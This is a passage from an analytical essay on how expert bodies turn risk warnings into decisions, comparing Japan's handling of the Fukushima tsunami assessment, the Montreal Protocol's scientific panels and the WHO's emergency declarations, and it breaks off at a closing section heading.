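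The committee had some link to the nuclear regulator. NISA was part of the economy ministry, whose top civil servant sat on the headquarters, and NISA knew about the assessment within weeks. But there was no formal step for turning a new finding about earthquakes into a decision about nuclear plants.

The economy ministry also promoted nuclear power. A regulator in that position is prone to regulatory capture, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation blamed capture for the accident. It concluded that TEPCO knew more than the officials regulating it and had used its close relationship with them to weaken or delay rules. The exchange of August 2002 fits this description well. In October 2012 TEPCO itself admitted that it had played down the tsunami risk because it feared the financial and regulatory consequences, as *Japan's TEPCO admits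 downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reported.

But capture doesn't fully explain the inaction. In January 2006 a committee of the government's disaster management council, which did not regulate the power industry, also left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning, which covered only large earthquakes known to have happened before. The state also argued in court that the economy minister had no power to order changes to the basic design of a plant that already had its permit. If officials believed this at the time, they had a reason not to act other than sympathy for TEPCO.

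### How a low grade becomes a reason to wait

TEPCO rejected the assessment seven months before the committee gave it a C, so the grade can't have caused that decision. But the grade shows how people can misuse an honest statement of uncertainty.

The committee based its grades mainly on the number of known past earthquakes. For an earthquake that could happen anywhere in a zone, two to four examples meant a C for probability, and five to nine meant a B. Only three were known, so the grade was a C. At an average of one every 133 years, two more would take about 270 years, so unless geologists found traces of older ones, a regulator that waited for a B would be waiting for two more of the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

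The committee explained that the grade described how certain the figure was, not how soon the earthquake might come. A grade of C meant that later research could raise or lower the 6% substantially. In its 2008 decision, TEPCO allowed only for a lower figure, and it operated the plant as though the probability were zero while the engineers did their research.

The A rating was misleading too. The committee expected a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2. The 2011 earthquake measured 9.1 and released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the assessment, because several sections of the fault broke together. Three similar earthquakes in 400 years were good evidence of how large the next one of that kind would be, but not of how large an earthquake the trench could produce.

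### The courts disagree

Thousands of evacuees sued TEPCO and the state. Four of these cases reached the Supreme Court in 2022, and high courts had already found the state liable in three of them, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. In one, the Sendai High Court held that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the level of the site, and that he should have used his powers by the end of 2006.

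The Supreme Court of Japan overturned this by three votes to one in *2021(Ju)342* (2022). The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered protection against the tsunami in the assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to fit the 2008 calculation, mainly to keep out water from the southeast. The real tsunami also came over the eastern side and stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings. The seawall would probably have failed to stop it, so the state did not have to pay. The majority did not decide whether the minister should have acted, so its ruling does not clear the regulator of neglect. Justice Kanno, who voted with the majority, wrote that it was hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had both been "excessively slow".

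Justice Kusano, also in the majority, concluded that even without new defences the plant would probably have survived the smaller earthquake the committee expected, because the weaker shaking would have left its outside power supply working. But this depended partly on luck, because on the day of the actual earthquake Unit 4's fuel happened to be in a storage pool and Unit 3 was drawing power through Unit 2. Kusano wrote that he was "filled with horror" at this, and that such dependence on chance could be a strong reason for finding that the state had breached its duty.

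Justice Miura dissented. He argued that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, and that no law or guide had ever made a seawall the only acceptable defence. A seawall would take years to build, and the plant would be running in known danger until then, so TEPCO would also have had to make the rooms with the emergency power equipment watertight. That was quicker, and the techniques already existed. In his view, the minister should have given the order by about July 2003, and the two measures together would probably have prevented the accident.

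The majority replied that few people in the industry thought more than a seawall was needed. The majority may have been right about what TEPCO would have done, but this reasoning also means that the less an industry has thought about a danger, the harder it is to hold its regulator liable for ignoring it. Miura objected to this and pointed out that outside experts could hardly have discussed the 2008 calculation, which appeared not to have been published.

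Lower courts have followed the majority. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court again found the state not liable, and it ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs, who had sought 2.9 billion (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

TEPCO's former executives also eventually won in court. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen ($94 billion) in a shareholder lawsuit. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court held that nuclear operators must prevent even unlikely accidents, and found that the four had put off decisions. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the High Court held that TEPCO should have respected the 2002 assessment, but that the assessment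 was not enough to justify urgent construction. The Supreme Court had already upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges in March 2025, agreeing with the lower courts that the accident was unpredictable (The Japan Times, 2025).

### Was action worth the cost at the time?

Unlike the courts, which had to decide who was legally responsible, a regulator in 2002 or 2008 had to decide whether the expected saving from acting, *p* × *L* × *s*, was greater than the cost.

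The decision in 2002 was only whether to run a simulation. It would have cost very little compared with a nuclear plant, and a 6% chance of a tsunami earthquake off that stretch of coast within 30 years easily justified it. NISA was right to ask TEPCO for the simulation and should not have given up when it did. The engineers' method was already available, so TEPCO could have had its 15.7-metre result more than five years earlier.

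By 2008 the decision was whether to build defences. Suppose a sceptical official gave the committee only an even chance of being right about Fukushima, and thought that one such earthquake in four would cause a meltdown. The annual risk of a meltdown would then be 1/530 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 2.4 in 10,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency's goal for existing reactors was an annual risk of severe core damage, from all causes, of no more than about 1 in 10,000. Kusano's analysis suggests that one in four may be too high, but even at one in ten, the risk from tsunami earthquakes alone would have nearly reached that level.

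Whether a particular defence was worth the money is less clear. The official's assumptions give a 0.47% chance of a meltdown over another 20 years of operation. TEPCO had spent 100 billion yen strengthening another plant after a 2007 earthquake, according to *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*. If a seawall cost the same and averted 80% of the loss, it would be worth building only if a meltdown would cost more than about 27 trillion yen. If watertight doors and better-protected generators cost 5 billion yen and averted half the loss, they would be worth installing if a meltdown would cost more than about 2.1 trillion yen.

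The Chernobyl accident had emptied whole towns in 1986, so the lower figure would have been easy to defend in 2008, but the higher one would have been much more controversial. TEPCO therefore had a reasonable case for doing more research before it built a seawall, but not for leaving the generators unprotected in the meantime. Protecting them would have been cheaper and quicker, whereas a seawall started in 2008 might not have been ready by March 2011.

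## The ozone treaty and its scientific panels

Japan's nuclear regulator let TEPCO put off acting on a danger that scientists could not prove, but governments acted on the warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage. In 1987, countries agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that also obliged them to keep reviewing the limits. Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff.

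### The hypothesis and the spray-can ban

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out how CFCs could destroy it. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

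The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had detected any loss of ozone. By 1976 balloon flights had confirmed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there. That September the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone (range 2% to 20%). Its experts thought governments would almost certainly have to restrict some uses, but they advised waiting up to two years for better measurements.

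US regulators announced their plans within a month and completed the ban on CFC spray cans in March 1978. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or cheaper hydrocarbon propellants, so even a small chance of serious harm justified the ban. Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators would have been much more expensive.

Progress then stalled. The European Community cut its aerosol use by only 30%, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a wider limit in 1980 but never adopted it. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government that had waited for a settled estimate would have had a better excuse not to act in 1984 than in 1976. Meanwhile, growth in other uses brought world production back to about its 1974 level.

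### What negotiators knew in 1987

In March 1985, countries signed the Vienna Convention, which covered research and monitoring. It disappointed many people because it had no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. In May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected the solar cycle or changes in winds.

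An expedition in 1986 found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine over Antarctica, but this did not settle the argument about what caused the ozone hole. The strongest evidence came from aircraft that flew through the hole in August and September 1987. Scientists announced the results on 30 September, two weeks after countries adopted the Montreal Protocol.

The negotiators therefore kept the hole out of their formal case, though it must have added to the public pressure on them. They relied on the older theory and on an international assessment by about 150 scientists, which showed that the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in the atmosphere between 1975 and 1985. They knew chlorine was building up and had good reason to think it would destroy ozone, but they did not know how much it would destroy or whether it had already caused the hole.

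Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol*, richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Most developing countries got ten more years. The treaty weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-12 counted as 1 and CFC-115 as 0.6, so a country using 100 tonnes of each had a total of 160 and could choose which to cut. This let companies start wherever substitutes were cheapest.

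A 50% cut in CFC emissions was too small to stop the gases building up in the atmosphere. If the atmosphere holds 8 million tonnes of CFC-12 and loses 1%, or 80,000 tonnes, each year, then world emissions of 450,000 tonnes a year would have to fall by 82% just to stop the total growing. In its analysis at the time, the EPA called for a cut of about 85%.

### How the treaty ties assessment to a decision

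The negotiators dealt with this by making the limits easy to tighten. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes an approach that started small and was gradually strengthened, with expert advice going to the member countries "unedited and uncensored for political convenience".

The countries that have joined the treaty, known as the parties, appoint expert panels at least a year before each review. There are now three panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, and they report to all the parties. Article 6, reprinted in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires the parties to assess their controls in light of the panels' evidence, "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter".

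Any party can propose a tighter limit on a listed substance, with six months' notice. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. This change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice of its adoption. No parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

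Many scientific panels report to governments that do not have to decide anything in response. Article 6 requires the parties to hold the review, although it does not require them to tighten any controls. If they do adopt a new limit through the adjustment procedure, a reluctant country cannot escape it by delaying ratification. This power is much stronger than a duty to reply, but it belongs to the parties, and the scientists only advise.

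### From a 50% cut to a complete phase-out

The first panels reported in 1989, when there were four because economics had its own. UNEP (1989) summarised their findings for a working group that met that August to prepare for the June 1990 review. The scientists now attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine and bromine from human activity. The technology panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In London the parties went slightly further and agreed to stop using them by then.

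The table shows the main changes for richer countries, except where it mentions developing ones. Halons are gases used to put out fires, and methyl bromide is a pesticide. HCFCs and HFCs replaced CFCs in many products. HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs do almost none, but both warm the climate.

| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs | Other substances |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Halons frozen from 1992 |
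| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | Halons cut by 100% from 2000; two solvents added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | Halons cut by 100% from 1994; HCFCs (100% from 2030) and methyl bromide added |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | Methyl bromide cut by 100% from 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | No change | Methyl bromide cut by 100% from 2005 |
| Montreal, 2007 | No change | Developing countries to cut HCFCs by 97.5% from 2030 |
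| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs added, with an 85% cut from 2036 |

Halons are the best example of what the technology panel could do. In 1987 governments considered them so valuable for fighting fires that they agreed only to a freeze. The panel's halon experts then pointed out that much of the gas escaped during tests and training, and that users could recycle existing stocks for the few essential uses. Richer countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production.

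A false alarm also contributed to the 1992 decision. That February, NASA scientists reported record levels of reactive chlorine over the far north and warned that an ozone hole might open there. Within days the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The Arctic air then warmed, and no hole opened that spring. The faster phase-out was still a good decision, because the chlorine levels really were high and the air might have stayed cold the next year.

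### Was ozone just an easy problem?

In *Contrasting approaches*, Benedick (1999) complained that frustration with climate talks had led some people to dismiss the Montreal Protocol as an "easy victory". As the former chief US negotiator, he had an obvious interest in the question, and the sceptics have a good case because ozone did have several advantages.

One explanation was that companies could find substitutes for CFCs. This clearly explains the spray-can ban. It is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, because most of the substitutes for refrigerators, foams and solvents were not yet on the market. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because it expected them to cost more and saw no reason for anyone to buy them without regulation. The treaty helped to create the market that made them worth developing.

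The industry was also concentrated. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few dozen companies made nearly all the rest, so governments had few producers to negotiate with and monitor. But the industry had been just as concentrated when it successfully opposed controls, so concentration can't explain why governments acted when they did.

Methyl bromide is a useful test because it went through the same panels and procedure as CFCs, with the same parties. Like CFCs, it had few producers, but American strawberry and tomato growers had trouble finding anything that worked as well. The treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses", and in 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 use. Some strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. Having good substitutes therefore seems to matter more than having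 few producers.

A scientific report probably determined when DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. The company came out in favour of international limits in 1986, but on 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A popular theory is that it changed sides because it had substitutes ready to sell. It did expect to profit from them, but its commercial interests can hardly have changed much in those three weeks.

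American leadership mattered too. The United States pushed for deep cuts in 1986 and 1987, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. The US government had a strong interest in a treaty. The EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have exceeded the costs even if they had been a hundred times smaller. But the United States had pushed for controls before the Vienna Convention and failed, so its leadership wasn't enough by itself.

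Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on how experts assessed the evidence. In the early 1980s, governments could pick whichever national report suited them. The international assessment before the Montreal talks gave them a shared account that was hard to dismiss, and after 1987 the technology panels did the same for what industry could achieve.

Parson's earlier article, *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, gives the best evidence for the second point. Around 1980, studies by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and the National Academy of Sciences relied heavily on information from industry. They estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25% and 50% respectively, whatever the price. About ten years later, the treaty's panel arrived at 95%. It also used industry experts, but many worked for companies that bought CFCs and needed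 to stop using them. Panel membership gave these companies early access to solutions, so they had a reason to send capable people and share what they knew.

The jump from 50% to 95% doesn't measure the effect of the panel alone, because by 1989 the treaty had made companies look harder for substitutes and the science had become much more alarming. Parson's explanation fits the tightening after 1987 better than it fits the treaty itself, which came before the panels. I think the panels most likely sped up cuts that substitutes made possible.

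### Recovery and the newest assessment

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme have published the executive summary of the latest science assessment, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The assessment covers proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could affect ozone. The treaty's parties will consider the panels' new reports in 2027.

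WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the previous assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Recovery takes this long because CFCs stay in the air for decades. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so even if emissions stop, about 61% of the CFC-12 in the air today will still be there in 50 years (*e*^(−50/100)).

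The size of the ozone hole in a single year gives little evidence about the long-term trend. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the pole. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

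In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production for years, so somebody was probably making it illegally.

The science panel's co-chairs can bring new findings to the parties' meetings (WMO, *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, 2026), so the parties did not have to wait for the next four-yearly assessment. Delegates discussed the problem in Vienna in July 2018 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary of the 40th Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*, 2018). In November the parties asked the panels to investigate and told countries to look for the source. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and prosecuted offenders,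 and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

This was a quick response by the standards of most warning bodies. It helped that CFC-11 was already illegal in China, so the government only had to enforce its own rules. The scientists also had evidence that did not depend on what countries chose to report. But they were lucky with the location, because few other regions have monitoring stations close enough to trace a source.

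The parties have been slower to act on emissions that are legal or harder to explain. They exempted CFCs and similar gases that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption was wrong. The 2022 assessment had already found larger feedstock emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). But IISD reported that the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

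At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed a similar gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

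## The World Health Organization's epidemic alarms

Experts who advise on a new epidemic may have only a few days and very poor data, whereas the scientists who advise the ozone treaty's members report on a schedule and usually have years to prepare. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can then declare a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm. It did so eight times between 2009 and 2024.

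WHO has had trouble both with raising the alarm and with getting governments to respond. Critics called its 2009 warning about H1N1 flu a false alarm. Its 2014 alarm about Ebola came late. In January 2020 it declared an emergency over COVID-19 with fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China, but many governments did little for weeks.

### Who raises the alarm, and on what evidence

WHO's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. A government that finds an unusual outbreak must assess it and notify WHO within 24 hours if it might be an international emergency. An outbreak qualifies if it is extraordinary, could spread to other countries, and may need a coordinated international response.

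WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country. The Director-General also appoints an emergency committee of outside experts, which should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the latest changes to these rules.

The committee looks at case counts, laboratory results and WHO's risk assessment, and the affected government can present its views. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a government that may be worried about losing trade and tourism. The meetings are short. The committee on the current Ebola epidemic had five hours for its August 2026 meeting, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

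The WHO's emergency committee only advises. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and countries don't have to follow them. A country has to explain itself only if it goes much further than WHO advises, for example by turning travellers away, and it faces no sanctions if it doesn't explain. A review committee's report in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) called this lack of sanctions the regulations' most important structural shortcoming. The European Systemic Risk Board's duty to act or explain is almost the opposite, because it makes governments justify doing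 too little.

### The flu pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 doctors found a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico and the United States, and WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency. WHO had a separate six-phase scale for flu, and on 11 June Chan moved to Phase 6, which meant a pandemic.

The early evidence was worrying. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August advisers to the US president described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the eventual toll. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an article about the review committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, gives estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths worldwide, similar to a fairly mild flu season. But the virus killed more children and young adults than seasonal flu does, so it took more years of life.

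Whether this was a false alarm depends on what WHO was announcing. Its official definition of a pandemic covered only how far a disease had spread, and H1N1 did spread around the world. But one of its web pages had said pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO changed that wording in May 2009 without explaining why. To anyone who remembered the old wording, the Phase 6 announcement sounded like a prediction that a huge number of people would die.

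Governments also had to order vaccines while the pandemic's severity was still very uncertain, as the WHO review pointed out. A year later, many were trying to get out of their contracts, and billions of dollars' worth of antiviral drugs lay unused in warehouses.

### The dispute over industry ties

In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ published an investigation into WHO's advisers, and a Council of Europe committee approved a report accusing health authorities of wasting public money. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* covered both.

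The most specific charge concerned WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs, which advised countries considering these drugs to stockpile them in advance. The expert who wrote it confirmed that Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. He said he had filled in a declaration of interests in 2002, but WHO never published it. WHO's 2003 rules recommended keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the affected part of the work, according to *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*.

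WHO had also kept the names of the 2009 emergency committee's members secret, except for the chair's. Some critics accused WHO of rushing the Phase 6 declaration to enrich vaccine makers, because it would trigger some governments' advance vaccine orders.

WHO repeatedly denied that companies had influenced it. Chan said commercial interests had played a part in her decisions "at no time, not for one second" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2010).

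Fineberg's review committee interviewed company representatives and WHO's staff and advisers, and read internal documents. It found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also found that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which seems inconsistent with a rush to help vaccine makers.

The reviewers criticised WHO's secrecy. Five committee members and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published the names and interests only in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. The reviewers also criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for consulting only part of the committee before moving to Phase 5, and for holding fewer press conferences after Phase 6.

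IP-Watch (2010) reported that critics also questioned the review's independence, because 13 of its 29 members came from the system that had managed the flu response. One was John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee. He later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it instead.

The review's conclusion is fairly convincing about the decision of June 2009, because the virus was visibly spreading. It is less reassuring about the 2004 guidance. Roche's payments don't prove that the advice was wrong, and WHO and drug companies draw on the same small group of flu specialists. Panels on AI face the same difficulty. But publishing the experts' names and interests from the start would have taken little effort and removed much of the suspicion. WHO's rules now require the Director-General to publish an emergency committee's membership along with its views.

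### The alarms of 2014 and 2020

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 deaths. It later appointed an outside panel, which judged the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic killed about 11,300 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

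Some observers think the attacks over H1N1 had made WHO too cautious. This is plausible but hard to prove, and officials had other reasons to hesitate. According to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained, they worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

The emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was almost evenly split, and WHO did not declare an emergency. On 30 January the committee advised a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

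The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which examined the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. It was more critical of the response that followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen instead of finding cases and preparing hospitals.

Many governments imposed strict measures only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force, and the regulations did not define it (Think Global Health, 2024). By then Italy's hospitals were overwhelmed, so it is unclear whether governments were responding to WHO or to the news from Italy.

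### How governments respond to a declaration

The WHO has declared too few emergencies for good statistics. Hoffman and Silverberg compared the H1N1, Ebola and Zika emergencies in a 2018 article and found that getting governments to act caused more delay than detecting the outbreak did. The response was faster when the disease was new and when it had infected US citizens, but not when it was more severe or threatened more people. These findings are only hypotheses because they rest on three cases.

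Governments also do things that WHO advises against. During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO recommended no general ban on travel or trade. In 2017, Rhymer and Speare studied countries' travel rules and found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded this advice, including 43 that effectively barred foreigners coming from the affected countries. Closing a border is quicker than preparing hospitals and much more visible to voters.

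None of this shows how much a declaration changes by itself, because researchers can't compare these cases with a similar epidemic in which WHO made no declaration.

### One signal for many decisions

An on-off alarm has to serve governments facing very different decisions. Suppose checking hospitals' supplies is worthwhile once the chance of a severe epidemic reaches 5%, but closing schools is worthwhile only at 60%. If WHO raises the alarm at 20%, the alarm will come too late for the first measure and too early for the second. A government that hears no alarm can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 19%.

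The emergency committee made a similar complaint in January 2020, objecting to the "restrictive binary nature" of the decision and suggesting an intermediate level of alert. Half its members already thought there was an emergency, but the formal result was the same as if they had all said no. Once WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January, it had no formal way to tell governments that the danger had grown.

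The committees have also applied the test for an emergency inconsistently, as Mullen and colleagues found in a 2020 review of the committees' published statements. Governments therefore can't easily tell how much danger an alarm represents.

Adding levels doesn't necessarily help, though. The flu scale of 2009 had six phases, and the review committee found that there were more phases than different responses. The phases also measured spread, but governments mostly needed to know about severity, so a country deciding whether to close its schools learned little from Phase 6. WHO replaced the scale with a simpler one in 2013 and told countries to base their actions on their own assessment of the risk.

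### Does a false alarm make people ignore the next one?

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. Suppose a government thinks a panel is equally likely to be good, with half its alarms coming true, or poor, with a tenth coming true. It should expect the first alarm to come true 30% of the time. If that alarm proves false, the chance that the panel is good falls from 50% to 36% (0.25 ÷ 0.70), and the next alarm has a 24% chance of coming true. A precaution worth taking at a 10% chance would still be worth taking. The "cry-wolf" effect is harmful when people discount later alarms by more than this or ignore them altogether.

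Much of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

Lim and colleagues found something different in 2019. In their surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, the share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and most people didn't know what the share was. I would give somewhat more weight to the earlier study by Simmons and Sutter, because it measured deaths, while Lim's team relied on what people said they did. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes more deadly.

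In a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to salt roads against ice. They made worse decisions when the advice to salt was very often wrong, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more. This is some evidence for stating probabilities instead of trying to avoid every false alarm.

The evidence from epidemics is thinner. In France, which had bought far more H1N1 vaccine than people wanted, surveys found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 9% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Many of them objected to the H1N1 vaccine in particular, and some worried about its safety, so the rise wasn't only a reaction to an exaggerated threat.

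France also let its stock of protective masks fall from more than 1.5 billion around 2009 to under 150 million by early 2020. Criticism of the spending on H1N1 probably made the cost of replacing them harder to defend, but the government had also decided that employers should buy more of their own masks.

Research supports a cry-wolf effect in some settings, but its size is uncertain. Nobody has shown that the 2009 alarm caused the slow response in 2020, and WHO had declared four other emergencies in between, including two over Ebola epidemics that killed thousands. False alarms may also make officials afraid to issue warnings, which may do as much harm as the public ignoring them.

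### The pandemic emergency

In June 2024 countries agreed to add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The change took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not opted out. The United States rejected the change. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains the opt-out procedure.

A pandemic emergency is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four further conditions:

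- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds those countries' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so WHO doesn't have to wait for the damage to occur. In February 2020, WHO could have used a second alarm like this to tell governments that the danger had grown. It would not have helped a week before the first declaration, when the committee wanted a level below a full emergency. Negotiators considered adding such a level, called an "early action alert", but dropped it.

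The higher level also adds little legal force. Under the amended regulations, WHO must issue temporary recommendations and work on fair access to medicines and vaccines at either level. But under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency.

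The Ebola epidemic of 2026 has tested the new system. On 17 May Tedros declared an international emergency over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. No vaccine or treatment for the virus has been approved. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the evidence he had. There were only ten confirmed cases, two of them in Uganda, but Congo had another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported.

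WHO (2026) noted that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The regulations allow this if the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. The committee met two days later and supported the decision.

Tedros and the committee concluded that it was not a pandemic emergency. The first condition was probably the main obstacle, because WHO rated the global risk as low. The distinction makes sense, but it makes the declaration sound less urgent than it would have before September 2025. Health Policy Watch, for example, described it as WHO's "second-highest level of alert".

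WHO raised this alarm much earlier in the epidemic than it did in 2014, but cases kept rising. By 18 August Congo had reported about 5,000 cases. Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. The committee warned that the epidemic could become deadlier than the one in West Africa, but again advised that it was not a pandemic emergency. The committee was "deeply concerned" that basic measures, such as finding cases and following up their contacts, were not reaching enough people.

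By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Fighting, shortages of money and transport, and people's fear made it hard to reach the rest.

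## What the cases have in common and where they differ

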